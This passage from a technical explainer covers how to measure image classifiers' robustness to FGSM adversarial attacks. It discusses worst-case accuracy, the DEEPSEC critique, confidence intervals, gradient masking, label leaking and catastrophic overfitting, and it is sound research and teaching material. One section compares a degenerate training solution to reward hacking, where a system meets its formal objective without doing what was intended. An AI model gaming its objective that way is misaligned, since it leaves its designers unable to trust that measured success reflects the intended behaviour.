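The measures can also rank models differently. Suppose a second model has 80% clean accuracy and 60% under attack. It loses 20 points and retains 75% of its clean accuracy, both better than the first model, but it classifies 30 fewer images per thousand correctly under attack. In the extreme case, a model that gives every image the same label has 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, with or without an attack, so its drop is zero and its retained share is 100%. The drop and the retained share describe how much an attack changes a model's behaviour, and they mean little without the clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the better headline figure because it directly bounds true robust accuracy.

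An attack can miss errors, so the measured accuracy drop and attack success rate are lower bounds on their true values. Describing a 27-point drop as "the most accuracy the model loses" is therefore wrong, because the true loss may be larger.

Many evaluation loops compute the accuracy of each batch and then average the batches, which gives too much weight to a small last batch. With 1,025 images in batches of 128, the last batch contains a single image. If the model gets 645 of the first 1,024 right and the last one wrong, averaging the nine batches gives 56.0%, while the correct figure is 62.9%. Adding up the correct answers across all batches and dividing by the total number of images avoids this error.

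An overall accuracy figure can hide a weak class. With 100 images in each of ten classes, 63% overall could mean 68% in nine classes and 18% in the tenth. If the weak class is "pedestrian", the average is the wrong figure to look at. HEART suggests adding other classification metrics, such as the false positive rate. For object detectors, it replaces accuracy with mean average precision, a score that depends on how well the predicted boxes match the true ones. The formula linking clean accuracy to attack success rate doesn't apply to mean average precision, because that score isn't a share of images.

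### The curve of accuracy against ε

Accuracy at one budget says little about other budgets. Here are two hypothetical models under FGSM, the first being the one above.

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 84% | 77% | 63% | 41% |
| Model B | 84% | 80% | 76% | 66% | 50% |

Model A does better up to 4/255 and model B from 8/255, so a ranking at a single budget depends on which budget the tester picked. Averaging each row into one score would hide this dependence without removing it, because the average still depends on which budgets are in the table.

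An FGSM accuracy curve can rise as the budget grows, which a curve of true robust accuracy can't do. Suppose the model classifies one image correctly at 2/255, wrongly at 4/255, correctly at 8/255 and wrongly at 16/255. At 8/255, FGSM steps past the misclassified region, so the image counts as correct. But the altered image from 4/255 is also within the 8/255 budget, so the model isn't robust on this image at 8/255.

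Counting an image as wrong at ε if FGSM succeeded at that budget or any smaller one prevents the accuracy curve from rising with ε. It also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at least as tight as the one from FGSM at ε alone. FGSM's gradient doesn't depend on ε, so one backward pass gives the direction for every budget, and each further budget takes only one more forward pass. The report should say that the accuracy at 8/255 combines several step sizes, because it may be lower than the accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 alone.

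A finer version looks for the smallest successful ε on each image. The curve's value at a given ε is then the share of images whose smallest successful ε is larger. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues run FGSM this way, with a line search followed by a binary search. The image above shows why the line search matters. A binary search between 0 and 16/255 would start at 8/255, find a correct answer, and then try only larger budgets, so it would miss the error at 4/255. A line search in steps of 2/255 finds that error, and the binary search can then look for the smallest successful ε between 2/255 and 4/255. This method can still miss an error between two points of the line search.

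Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against attack strength, meaning the effort spent attacking each image. For one iterative attack on CIFAR-10, they compare 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations. FGSM has no such curve because it always takes one step.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks with the same budget on five images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack.

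| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, so the mean and the lower of the two figures are both 60%. But the model gets only one of the five images right under both attacks, so worst-case accuracy is 20%. This is the model's accuracy against an attacker with full access to it, who can run both attacks on each image and use whichever works. The 60% is its accuracy against an attacker who chooses one attack for all the images before seeing any results.

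In symbols, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model is right on image i under attack j, and 0 if it is wrong. With n images,

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

Worst-case accuracy is each example's minimum score across attacks, averaged over the examples. AutoAttack computes it this way. Averaging over examples first and then taking the minimum across attacks gives the accuracy under the single most effective attack, which is never lower than worst-case accuracy and can be much higher.

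The mean over attacks is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since each figure in it is one. But it is a loose bound, and a tester can make it looser by adding weak attacks. In the example, a third attack that returns every image unchanged would raise the mean to 73.3%. Worst-case accuracy would stay at 20%, because adding an attack cannot raise it.

Published tables often list only the total for each attack. If accuracy is a under one attack and b under another, a reader with only these totals can conclude no more than that worst-case accuracy is between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. For the five images, the range is 20% to 60%. Attacks that use similar gradients tend to fool the model on the same images, so their worst-case accuracy tends to be closer to the top of the range.

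All the attacks in a worst-case figure should have the same threat model. Evaluators can combine an L∞ attack at 8/255 with an L2 attack at 0.5 by taking the worst result for each image, but the figure then measures accuracy against an attacker who may choose either kind of change. It will usually be lower than the figure for either norm alone, so it isn't comparable with results for a single norm.

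### The DEEPSEC dispute

A 2019 dispute shows how much damage these choices can do. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a platform for testing attacks and defences under uniform conditions. The platform includes 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's web page (NESA, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*). Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the results were badly misleading, and presented the same critique as a poster at the same conference.

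The DEEPSEC paper reports that FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST model on 30.4% of images. Carlini disputes this result and reports that his own implementation fooled the same model on 66%. These rates correspond to accuracies under attack of 69.6% and 34%.

An unfinished draft of the critique has different figures and more detail about the method. In it, Carlini reran the DEEPSEC code and got an attack success rate of 38.3%. He then loaded the model's weights into a second deep-learning framework, checked that the two copies agreed on every training and test image, and attacked the new copy with the CleverHans library, which gave a success rate of 61%. The altered images had the same success rate against the original model, so the conversion between frameworks can't explain the gap.

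The draft treats the difference between 30.4% and 38.3% as statistically significant. The final version drops the 38.3% and reports 16 runs of the DEEPSEC code, with a mean success rate of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, single runs of 30.4% and 38.3% would both be unremarkable. But the other implementations' results of 61% and 66% are more than four standard deviations above the mean, which is strong evidence that DEEPSEC's FGSM was too weak, even though Carlini couldn't explain in the draft what was wrong with the code.

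Carlini found problems beyond FGSM, with at least one significant flaw in each of the four attacks and one defence he examined. JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, succeeded on 76% of images with DEEPSEC's implementation and 95% with the official one. DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a smaller network than the method requires, mixed clean images into the loss and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83. Carlini suggests these differences may explain why DEEPSEC found a weaker form of adversarial training to be better.

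Correct code wouldn't have fixed the comparison of defences, because the attacks never targeted the defended models. DEEPSEC computed altered images with an undefended model and then tested each defended model on the same images. The instructions in Ling and colleagues' code repository confirm that users generate the adversarial examples before they prepare the defended models. This test measures transfer. That is reasonable to measure, but the paper described the evaluation as white-box, which requires using the defended model's own gradients.

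DEEPSEC then averaged over attacks and highlighted NAT, a form of adversarial training, as the best defence on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average accuracy. Carlini objects that earlier work with stronger attacks had already found NAT less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method under every norm. The averages also combined different threat models. Carlini explains that an average of 60% would mean an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0, the number of changed pixels, 5% of the time) and then a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. The weights reflect how many attacks of each kind were in the comparison, so adding another L2 attack could change a defence's score even if the defence stayed the same.

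DEEPSEC mistakenly compared success rates with different denominators, because it scored each attack only on the images where that attack had fooled the undefended model. LLC, a single-step attack aimed at the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, had fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 model on 134 of 1,000 images. ILLC, its iterative version, had fooled it on all 1,000. Against the adversarially trained model, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 38.8% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, so the weaker attack looked more than twice as strong.

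Converting the percentages to counts shows why they can't be compared directly. LLC fooled the defended model on 52 of its 134 images, and ILLC on 163 of 1,000. DEEPSEC didn't report LLC's results on the other 866 images, so LLC's success rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 5.2% to 91.8%. The 134 images were also the ones on which a weak attack had already worked once, and such images are probably easier to attack on other models too. Scoring every attack on the same 1,000 original images, with failed attempts included, would have made the two figures comparable.

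In DEEPSEC, an attacker on MNIST did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This should have raised suspicion without any new experiments, because every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6. In the draft, Carlini attributes this kind of anomaly to FGSM, whose single step can overshoot as described above.

Carlini concludes that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's main tables except as evidence about transfer. Neither the code repository nor the project page answers the critique. The repository mentions only that the code has been restructured for readability, and both pages invite users to contribute updated implementations. Dong and colleagues later built their own benchmark with Carlini's criticisms in mind. They used each defence's original code and trained model, and replaced the averages with curves.

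Anyone can use arithmetic to check the criticisms about averages and denominators, without trusting Carlini's experiments. The criticism about FGSM does depend on his experiments, but two implementations gave roughly double the published figure.

### What can vary between runs

FGSM has no random step, so on a fixed, deterministic model and a fixed set of images it gives the same accuracy every time, apart from rare changes due to rounding. Repeating it 20 times and getting a standard deviation of zero shows only that the code is deterministic. Anyone who reports "five runs" therefore has to state what differed between them, because that determines how to combine the results.

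| What varies | How to combine the results |
|---|---|
| Attack randomness | Worst result for each image |
| Training seed | Every model's accuracy, with the mean and spread |
| Model randomness | Average over random draws for each image |
| Test sample | One accuracy with a confidence interval |

The differences arise because an attacker controls only some of the randomness. They can restart an attack as often as time allows and keep the best result, but they cannot choose a deployed model's training seed or the random numbers it draws when classifying an image.

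#### Attack randomness

Some versions of FGSM first move the input to a random point within the budget, compute the gradient there, take the step, and bring any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Each random start can give a different altered image. If the model misclassifies any of them, it isn't robust on the original image, so the tester should take the worst result per image, as with several attacks.

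Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, a model gets 600 right on every restart and 300 wrong on every restart. On each of the remaining 100, every restart has a 30% chance of fooling it. Accuracy is then about 67%, whether measured on a single restart or averaged over ten. Taking the worst result per image over ten restarts lowers it to about 60.3%, because each of those 100 images has only a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of surviving all ten. More restarts can lower this worst-case figure but never raise it, so the report has to state how many were used, and two models need the same number for a fair comparison.

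#### Training seeds

Training the same network twice with different random seeds gives two different models, so a paper needs to test more than one to support a claim that a training method produces robust models. A company that plans to deploy one particular model has to test that model and can't rely on the accuracy of models trained with other seeds.

Suppose five seeds give accuracies under FGSM of 63.0%, 61.8%, 64.1%, 62.6% and 47.5%. The mean is 59.8% and the standard deviation is 6.9 points, but these two figures don't show that four of the accuracies are within about two points of one another and the fifth is far below. Five numbers take up little space, so the report should print all of them. Accuracy under FGSM can also be similar across seeds when a stronger attack would show that one has failed, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

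A confidence interval for the mean over seeds must account for how few seeds there are. With five seeds, the usual 95% interval, based on the t distribution, extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean. This interval assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, which the outlier here makes doubtful.

Reporting only the best seed overstates the method's accuracy. Someone who wants to deploy the best of five models should choose it on a validation set and then test it once on separate images. Taking the worst result per image across seeds understates the method's accuracy, because it assumes an attacker who can choose which of the five models to face for each image. The resulting accuracy might be lower than that of any of the five.

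#### Randomised models

Some defences make the model random, for instance by resizing each input by a random amount or leaving dropout on. The model may then classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the natural measure is expected accuracy. To estimate it, the tester runs the model many times on each altered image, records the share of correct answers and averages these shares over the test set. The attack should also average the gradient over many random draws before taking its sign, since a gradient from one draw may give a direction that doesn't work for others.

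Counting an image as wrong if the model fails on any of several draws measures accuracy against an attacker who gets several attempts, not one. If the model is right 90% of the time on some altered image, the chance that it is right on 20 independent draws in a row is 12%. That figure is appropriate for a login system that allows 20 attempts and where one success is enough, but not for a model that classifies each image once. The report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

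The worst-case rule can also understate the accuracy of a randomised model. Suppose ten restarts produce ten altered versions of an image, and the model classifies each version correctly 90% of the time. If the tester scores each version with a single draw and keeps the worst result, the image counts as correct only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though no single version fools the model more than 10% of the time. The tester can avoid this by estimating how often each version fools the model over many draws, selecting the one that does so most often, and scoring that version again on fresh draws.

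The same reasoning determines the order of operations when several kinds of randomness occur together. For one trained model, the tester first averages each altered image's score over the model's random draws, then selects the most damaging version of each image across attacks and restarts. If the model is random, the tester rescores the selected versions before averaging over images. Repeating this for each training seed gives the list of accuracies to report.

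### Sampling error and confidence intervals

Even a deterministic result depends on which images are in the test set. If the images are a random sample from some larger population, and the accuracy under attack is p on n images, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.63 and n = 1,000, this is 1.5 percentage points. Carlini's repeated runs of DEEPSEC varied more than the formula predicts for samples of that size. With a success rate of 32.7%, drawing a fresh sample of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The observed 6.8 points would require samples of only about 48 images. If the runs used anything like 1,000 images, something besides the sample must have varied, such as dropout that the code had left on. Carlini doesn't identify the cause. Whatever it was, a comparison based on one run per attack would be very unreliable, because the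 difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 9.6 points and would have to reach about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works well for moderate accuracies and large samples, and fails near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 200 attacked images right, its standard error is zero, and the interval claims that the accuracy is exactly zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

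[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For zero correct out of 200, it runs from 0% to 1.9%. For an accuracy of 63%, the sample size makes a large difference.

| Images | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 points | 56.1% to 69.4% | 13.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 60.0% to 65.9% | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 62.0% to 63.9% | 1.9 points |

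Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images. FGSM takes so little compute that there is rarely a good reason to stop at 200. Slower attacks often force a smaller sample, which the tester should choose at random, because the first 200 images of a dataset sorted by class might all belong to the same class.

The same formula works for worst-case accuracy, because each image still counts as right or wrong. For accuracy over initially correct examples, n is the number of those examples. In the running example, 630 correct out of 900 gives 70%, with an interval from 66.9% to 72.9%. A randomised model's expected accuracy is the average of each image's share of correct answers, so the tester can use the standard error of an average, which is the standard deviation of the shares divided by √n.

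These intervals assume that images are independent. Frames from the same video aren't, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Suppose 1,000 frames come from 20 videos, 50 from each, and the results of any two frames from the same video have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the accuracy is then 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times larger than the formula gives, so the 1,000 frames provide about as much precision as 93 independent ones. An interval based on how much the per-video accuracies vary accounts for this correlation.

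An interval for accuracy under FGSM accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test images, but not for errors that FGSM missed. In the running example, the upper end of the interval, 65.9%, can serve as a cautious upper limit on true robust accuracy, but true robust accuracy could be well below the lower end, 60.0%. The interval alone doesn't determine whether a model passes, which depends on a rule fixed before the test.

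### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose FGSM attacks two models on the same 1,000 images, using each model's own gradients, and they classify 630 and 660 correctly. Their Wilson intervals, 60.0% to 65.9% and 63.0% to 68.9%, overlap. This overlap is not enough to conclude that the difference could be chance, because separate intervals don't account for the models sharing the same easy and difficult images.

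A paired comparison uses only the images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the models were equally accurate on the wider population, each would be right on about half of these images. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. Each model's total number of correct answers isn't enough to determine the result, as two possible sets of results show.

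| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 600 | 450 |
| Only the first right | 30 | 180 |
| Only the second right | 60 | 210 |
| Both wrong | 310 | 160 |
| Difference in accuracy | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.1 to 4.9 points | −0.9 to 6.9 points |
| p-value | about 0.002 | about 0.14 |

In case 1, the models disagree on 90 images, and a split of 30 to 60 would be very unusual if they were equally accurate. In case 2, they disagree on 390, and a split of 180 to 210 is quite ordinary. The intervals come from the standard error of a paired difference. If b and c are the two counts of disagreement, it is

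√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

A tester who saved only the two totals couldn't tell these cases apart.

McNemar's test treats the two models as fixed, so it can't show that one training method is better than another. That claim requires training several seeds with each method and checking that the gap is large compared with the spread between seeds. A small p-value also doesn't show that the model with higher accuracy under FGSM is more robust. If FGSM misses more errors on the second model than on the first, the second model's 3-point lead may be real and repeatable even though that model is less robust.

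## How a model can pass FGSM without being robust

FGSM misses an adversarial example when its one step goes too far or in the wrong direction. Either can happen on an ordinary model, but some kinds of training make such misses so common that a model with no measurable robustness keeps most of its accuracy under FGSM.

### Overshooting

Suppose a model with one input feature is correct everywhere except between x = 0.53 and x = 0.56. For an input at x = 0.50 with ε = 0.1, that whole region is within the attack budget. If the loss rises from x = 0.50 to a peak at x = 0.545 and then falls, the gradient at x = 0.50 points toward the region. But FGSM takes the full step to x = 0.60, where the model is correct, so the example counts as correct under attack.

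PGD with steps of 0.025 moves to 0.525 and then to 0.55, where the model is wrong. The slope has reversed at 0.55, so the next step goes back to 0.525, and the attack keeps alternating between the two points. Code that scores only the last point would find the error after an even number of steps and miss it after an odd number, so it's better to keep any point the model gets wrong. FGSM would find the error at ε = 0.04 but not at 0.1.

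Large networks show the same pattern. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports results for an undefended Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, under LLC, the single-step attack that aims at the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% without an attack to 27.2% at budgets of both 4 and 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, then rose to 29.5% at 16. Like FGSM, LLC moves each image in the same direction at every budget. At least 2.3% of the images were therefore misclassified after a step of 8 but classified correctly after a step of 16 in the same direction.

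Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, plotted the average loss against the size of the FGSM step for two CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose steadily for the network trained on PGD examples, but not for the one trained on FGSM examples. Counting an image as wrong if any smaller step succeeds, as suggested earlier, catches errors along FGSM's direction but not errors in other directions.

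### Gradient masking

Now suppose the model is wrong everywhere above 0.53, but a small ripple makes the loss at exactly 0.50 slope upwards to the left. FGSM then steps left to 0.40, where the model is correct. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, FGSM finds no errors at any step size up to 0.1, even though the model misclassifies more than a third of the range from 0.40 to 0.60.

A component of the model can cause gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. Besides the non-differentiable and random components described earlier, a very long chain of computations can have this effect by making the gradient vanish or explode.

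Ordinary networks with no defence at all can have a milder version of the problem. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a conventionally trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. It kept 21.90% accuracy under FGSM and 0.02% under PGD. They identified two faults in the gradient:

- The loss was close to zero on confidently classified images, which caused the rounding problem described earlier.
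- The perturbation switched some of the network's units on or off, so the gradient at the original image described a different set of active units from the one that processed the altered image.

They then attacked the surviving images again, using a different target label in the loss and replacing the switching units with smooth substitutes in the backward pass. Accuracy under the single-step attack fell from 21.90% to 5.94%. Some of that drop may come from giving FGSM extra attempts, but it shows that a single better-aimed step was enough to make the model misclassify most of the surviving images.

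### The degenerate solution of single-step training

Training can also produce masked gradients, especially training on single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on a mixture of clean images and LLC examples. At a budget of 8, its accuracy under LLC was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for the undefended network. The training helped very little against the iterative version of LLC, under which accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the undefended network.

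Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why this can happen. Ideally, adversarial training would choose the weights that minimise the average of

max L(x', y), taken over every x' in the permitted set

Finding that maximum is impractical, so single-step training substitutes the output of the attack and minimises the average of

L(x + ε·sign(∇L), y)

The second expression contains the model's own gradient, so changing the weights changes both the attack and the model's response to it. Training can make this loss small in two ways. The model can have a low loss throughout the permitted set, which is real robustness, or its loss surface can curve so sharply near each training image that the gradient leads to a harmless point while the loss elsewhere in the set stays high. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the minimum either way, and the training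 objective doesn't distinguish between them. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution degenerate and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective without doing what its designer intended.

The argument shows that a degenerate solution exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Tramèr and colleagues checked whether training had found such a solution in the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/256. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

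| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| LLC | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| LLC computed on another network (Inception v4) | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two smaller LLC steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random step, then LLC | 20.0% | 35.2% |

The last attack uses half the budget for a random step and half for a gradient step. It computes only one gradient, as LLC does, yet it lowered the trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, further than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. On a second adversarially trained network, however, the two gradient steps were slightly more effective. Perturbations from Inception v4 also lowered the first network's accuracy further than its own did, although an attacker with full access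 to a network should do at least as well as one without.

The problem was the direction of the gradient. The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so a tester who checked only for zero gradients would have found nothing wrong. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This suggests that training had weakened the attack itself, as the theory predicts, rather than only making the network more resistant to it.

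Adding a random step to the attack used in training does not guarantee robustness. One MNIST network trained this way kept over 90% accuracy under the same randomised attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Masked gradients have misled researchers who used much stronger attacks than FGSM. Athalye and colleagues reviewed nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, not a defence as such. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. The slides for their talk on the paper give a total of 13 defence papers, one more than these groups add up to.

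Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks designed for each of these defences broke six completely and one partly, within the threat models stated in the original papers. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. These figures are for the defence alone, although some of the papers combined it with adversarial training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the result as seven of nine defences not working, which slightly overstates it because one kept 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

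The review shows that gradient masking can defeat attacks with hundreds of steps if each step relies on the same bad gradients, so a single-step attack like FGSM is even less likely to succeed. It doesn't measure how often FGSM misleads people, because iterative attacks were already standard practice and the defences appeared to resist those too.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on FGSM examples. It classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but an FGSM attack with a budget of 8 raised its accuracy on the same images to 88.7%.

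Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's use of the true label y to compute the gradient of L(x, y), which makes every perturbation depend on y. A single step turns the label into a simple, predictable pattern, and a network that sees many such patterns in training can learn which label each one goes with. During the test, the tester gives the true labels to the attack, and the network can infer them from the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They report that it disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, and also when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting perturbations were less predictable.

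The extra accuracy must come from images that the model got wrong before the attack. The attack corrected at least 12.1% of all the images, more than half of the 23.4% that were initially wrong. Under this report's definition of accuracy under attack, those images would still count as wrong, so the result couldn't have exceeded 76.6%. That scoring is right, but it hides the clearest symptom of label leaking, so a tester should separately record how many initially wrong images the attack corrects.

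Kurakin and colleagues recommend against using FGSM with true labels to evaluate robustness, and suggest using the model's predicted labels instead. This has a limited effect because the two labels differ only on images that the model gets wrong. A network that has learned to recognise the pattern can still do so on every image it classifies correctly. The change mostly removes the accidental corrections, which proper scoring already excludes.

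*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use true labels, and argues that leaking is a natural result of training on single-step examples. On this account, a small step in the FGSM direction can lower such a network's loss, which raises accuracy without the network using any information in the perturbation.

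But one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues suggests that the label matters. Under FGSM with a budget of 8, a network trained on FGSM examples had 85.3% accuracy. A network trained on examples computed with the predicted label had 40.9%, barely more than the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. Both mechanisms may be at work.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. In the adversarially trained MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper, Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy under FGSM stayed below clean accuracy, as it would without leaking.

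### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fail within one. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives an example from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become much more robust.

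The name "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead, because *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the network as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training data. Accuracy under FGSM rises on held-out images too, whereas ordinary overfitting would show up as poor accuracy on them. The paper shows the same kind of collapse with a different one-step attack, so FGSM isn't the only possible trigger.

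#### What changes inside the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, its average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. When the average is 0.95, the loss is close to linear within the budget, so FGSM's single step is nearly optimal. Once it has fallen to 0.05, the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting gradients elsewhere within the budget. This is the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described, and the network reached it suddenly after a long period of real progress.

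Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the agreement between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible.

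#### Preventing it

Wong and colleagues proposed starting each training perturbation from a random point within the budget. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| FGSM perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| From the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
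| From a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two failed networks have two of the three highest clean accuracies in the table, so clean accuracy does not reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM training fails because it moves every feature by the full budget, which exposes the network to too narrow a set of perturbations, and that random starts add variety.

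Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD perturbations after pushing every feature to the edge of the budget, which removes the variety. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety doesn't seem to matter. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts, when both were stopped early. This is fairly strong evidence for their explanation, at least on CIFAR-10.

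A random start also only postpones the problem. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Two other fast training methods, including one with two PGD steps, collapsed at larger budgets. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for disagreement between gradients:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

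Later work has looked for remedies that take less compute. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report that adding noise to the training images is enough to prevent the collapse, without the extra compute. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several other methods, including learned starting points and perturbations carried over from earlier epochs, and says that existing methods still don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026), which proposes second-order attacks for fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to see whether other methods overcome the collapse, so new methods are still being tested for this problem six years after Wong and colleagues named it.

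The collapse doesn't always happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet with plain FGSM training at 2/255 and 4/255. But you can't tell from accuracy under FGSM whether a particular training run collapsed, and higher accuracy may be a sign that it did.

### A comparison on CIFAR-10

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran the same attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 models. The table shows some of the results at 8/255.

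| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training at 8/255, stable | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM training at 8/255, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
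| PGD training at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation (published defence) | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |
| Most robust published defence under AutoAttack | 88.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

The two models trained with FGSM at 8/255 are the most useful pair to compare. Gomes describes this kind of training as extremely unstable and includes one run that collapsed, but doesn't say whether the two runs differed only in their random seed. If they did, a developer choosing between them by either clean or FGSM accuracy would pick the collapsed model, which is 11 points more accurate on clean images and 39.5 points more accurate under FGSM. But its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0%, compared with 26.0% for the other model.

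Neither of the two ordinary ResNet-18 models had a defence or any measurable robustness, but the one trained for 80 more epochs kept 43.0% accuracy under FGSM, while the other kept 3.0%. If FGSM were the only test, the model trained for longer would appear 40 percentage points more robust. Longer training tends to make a network more confident, so the near-zero losses that Lee and Chandrakasan found in ordinary networks may partly explain the difference, but Gomes doesn't test this.

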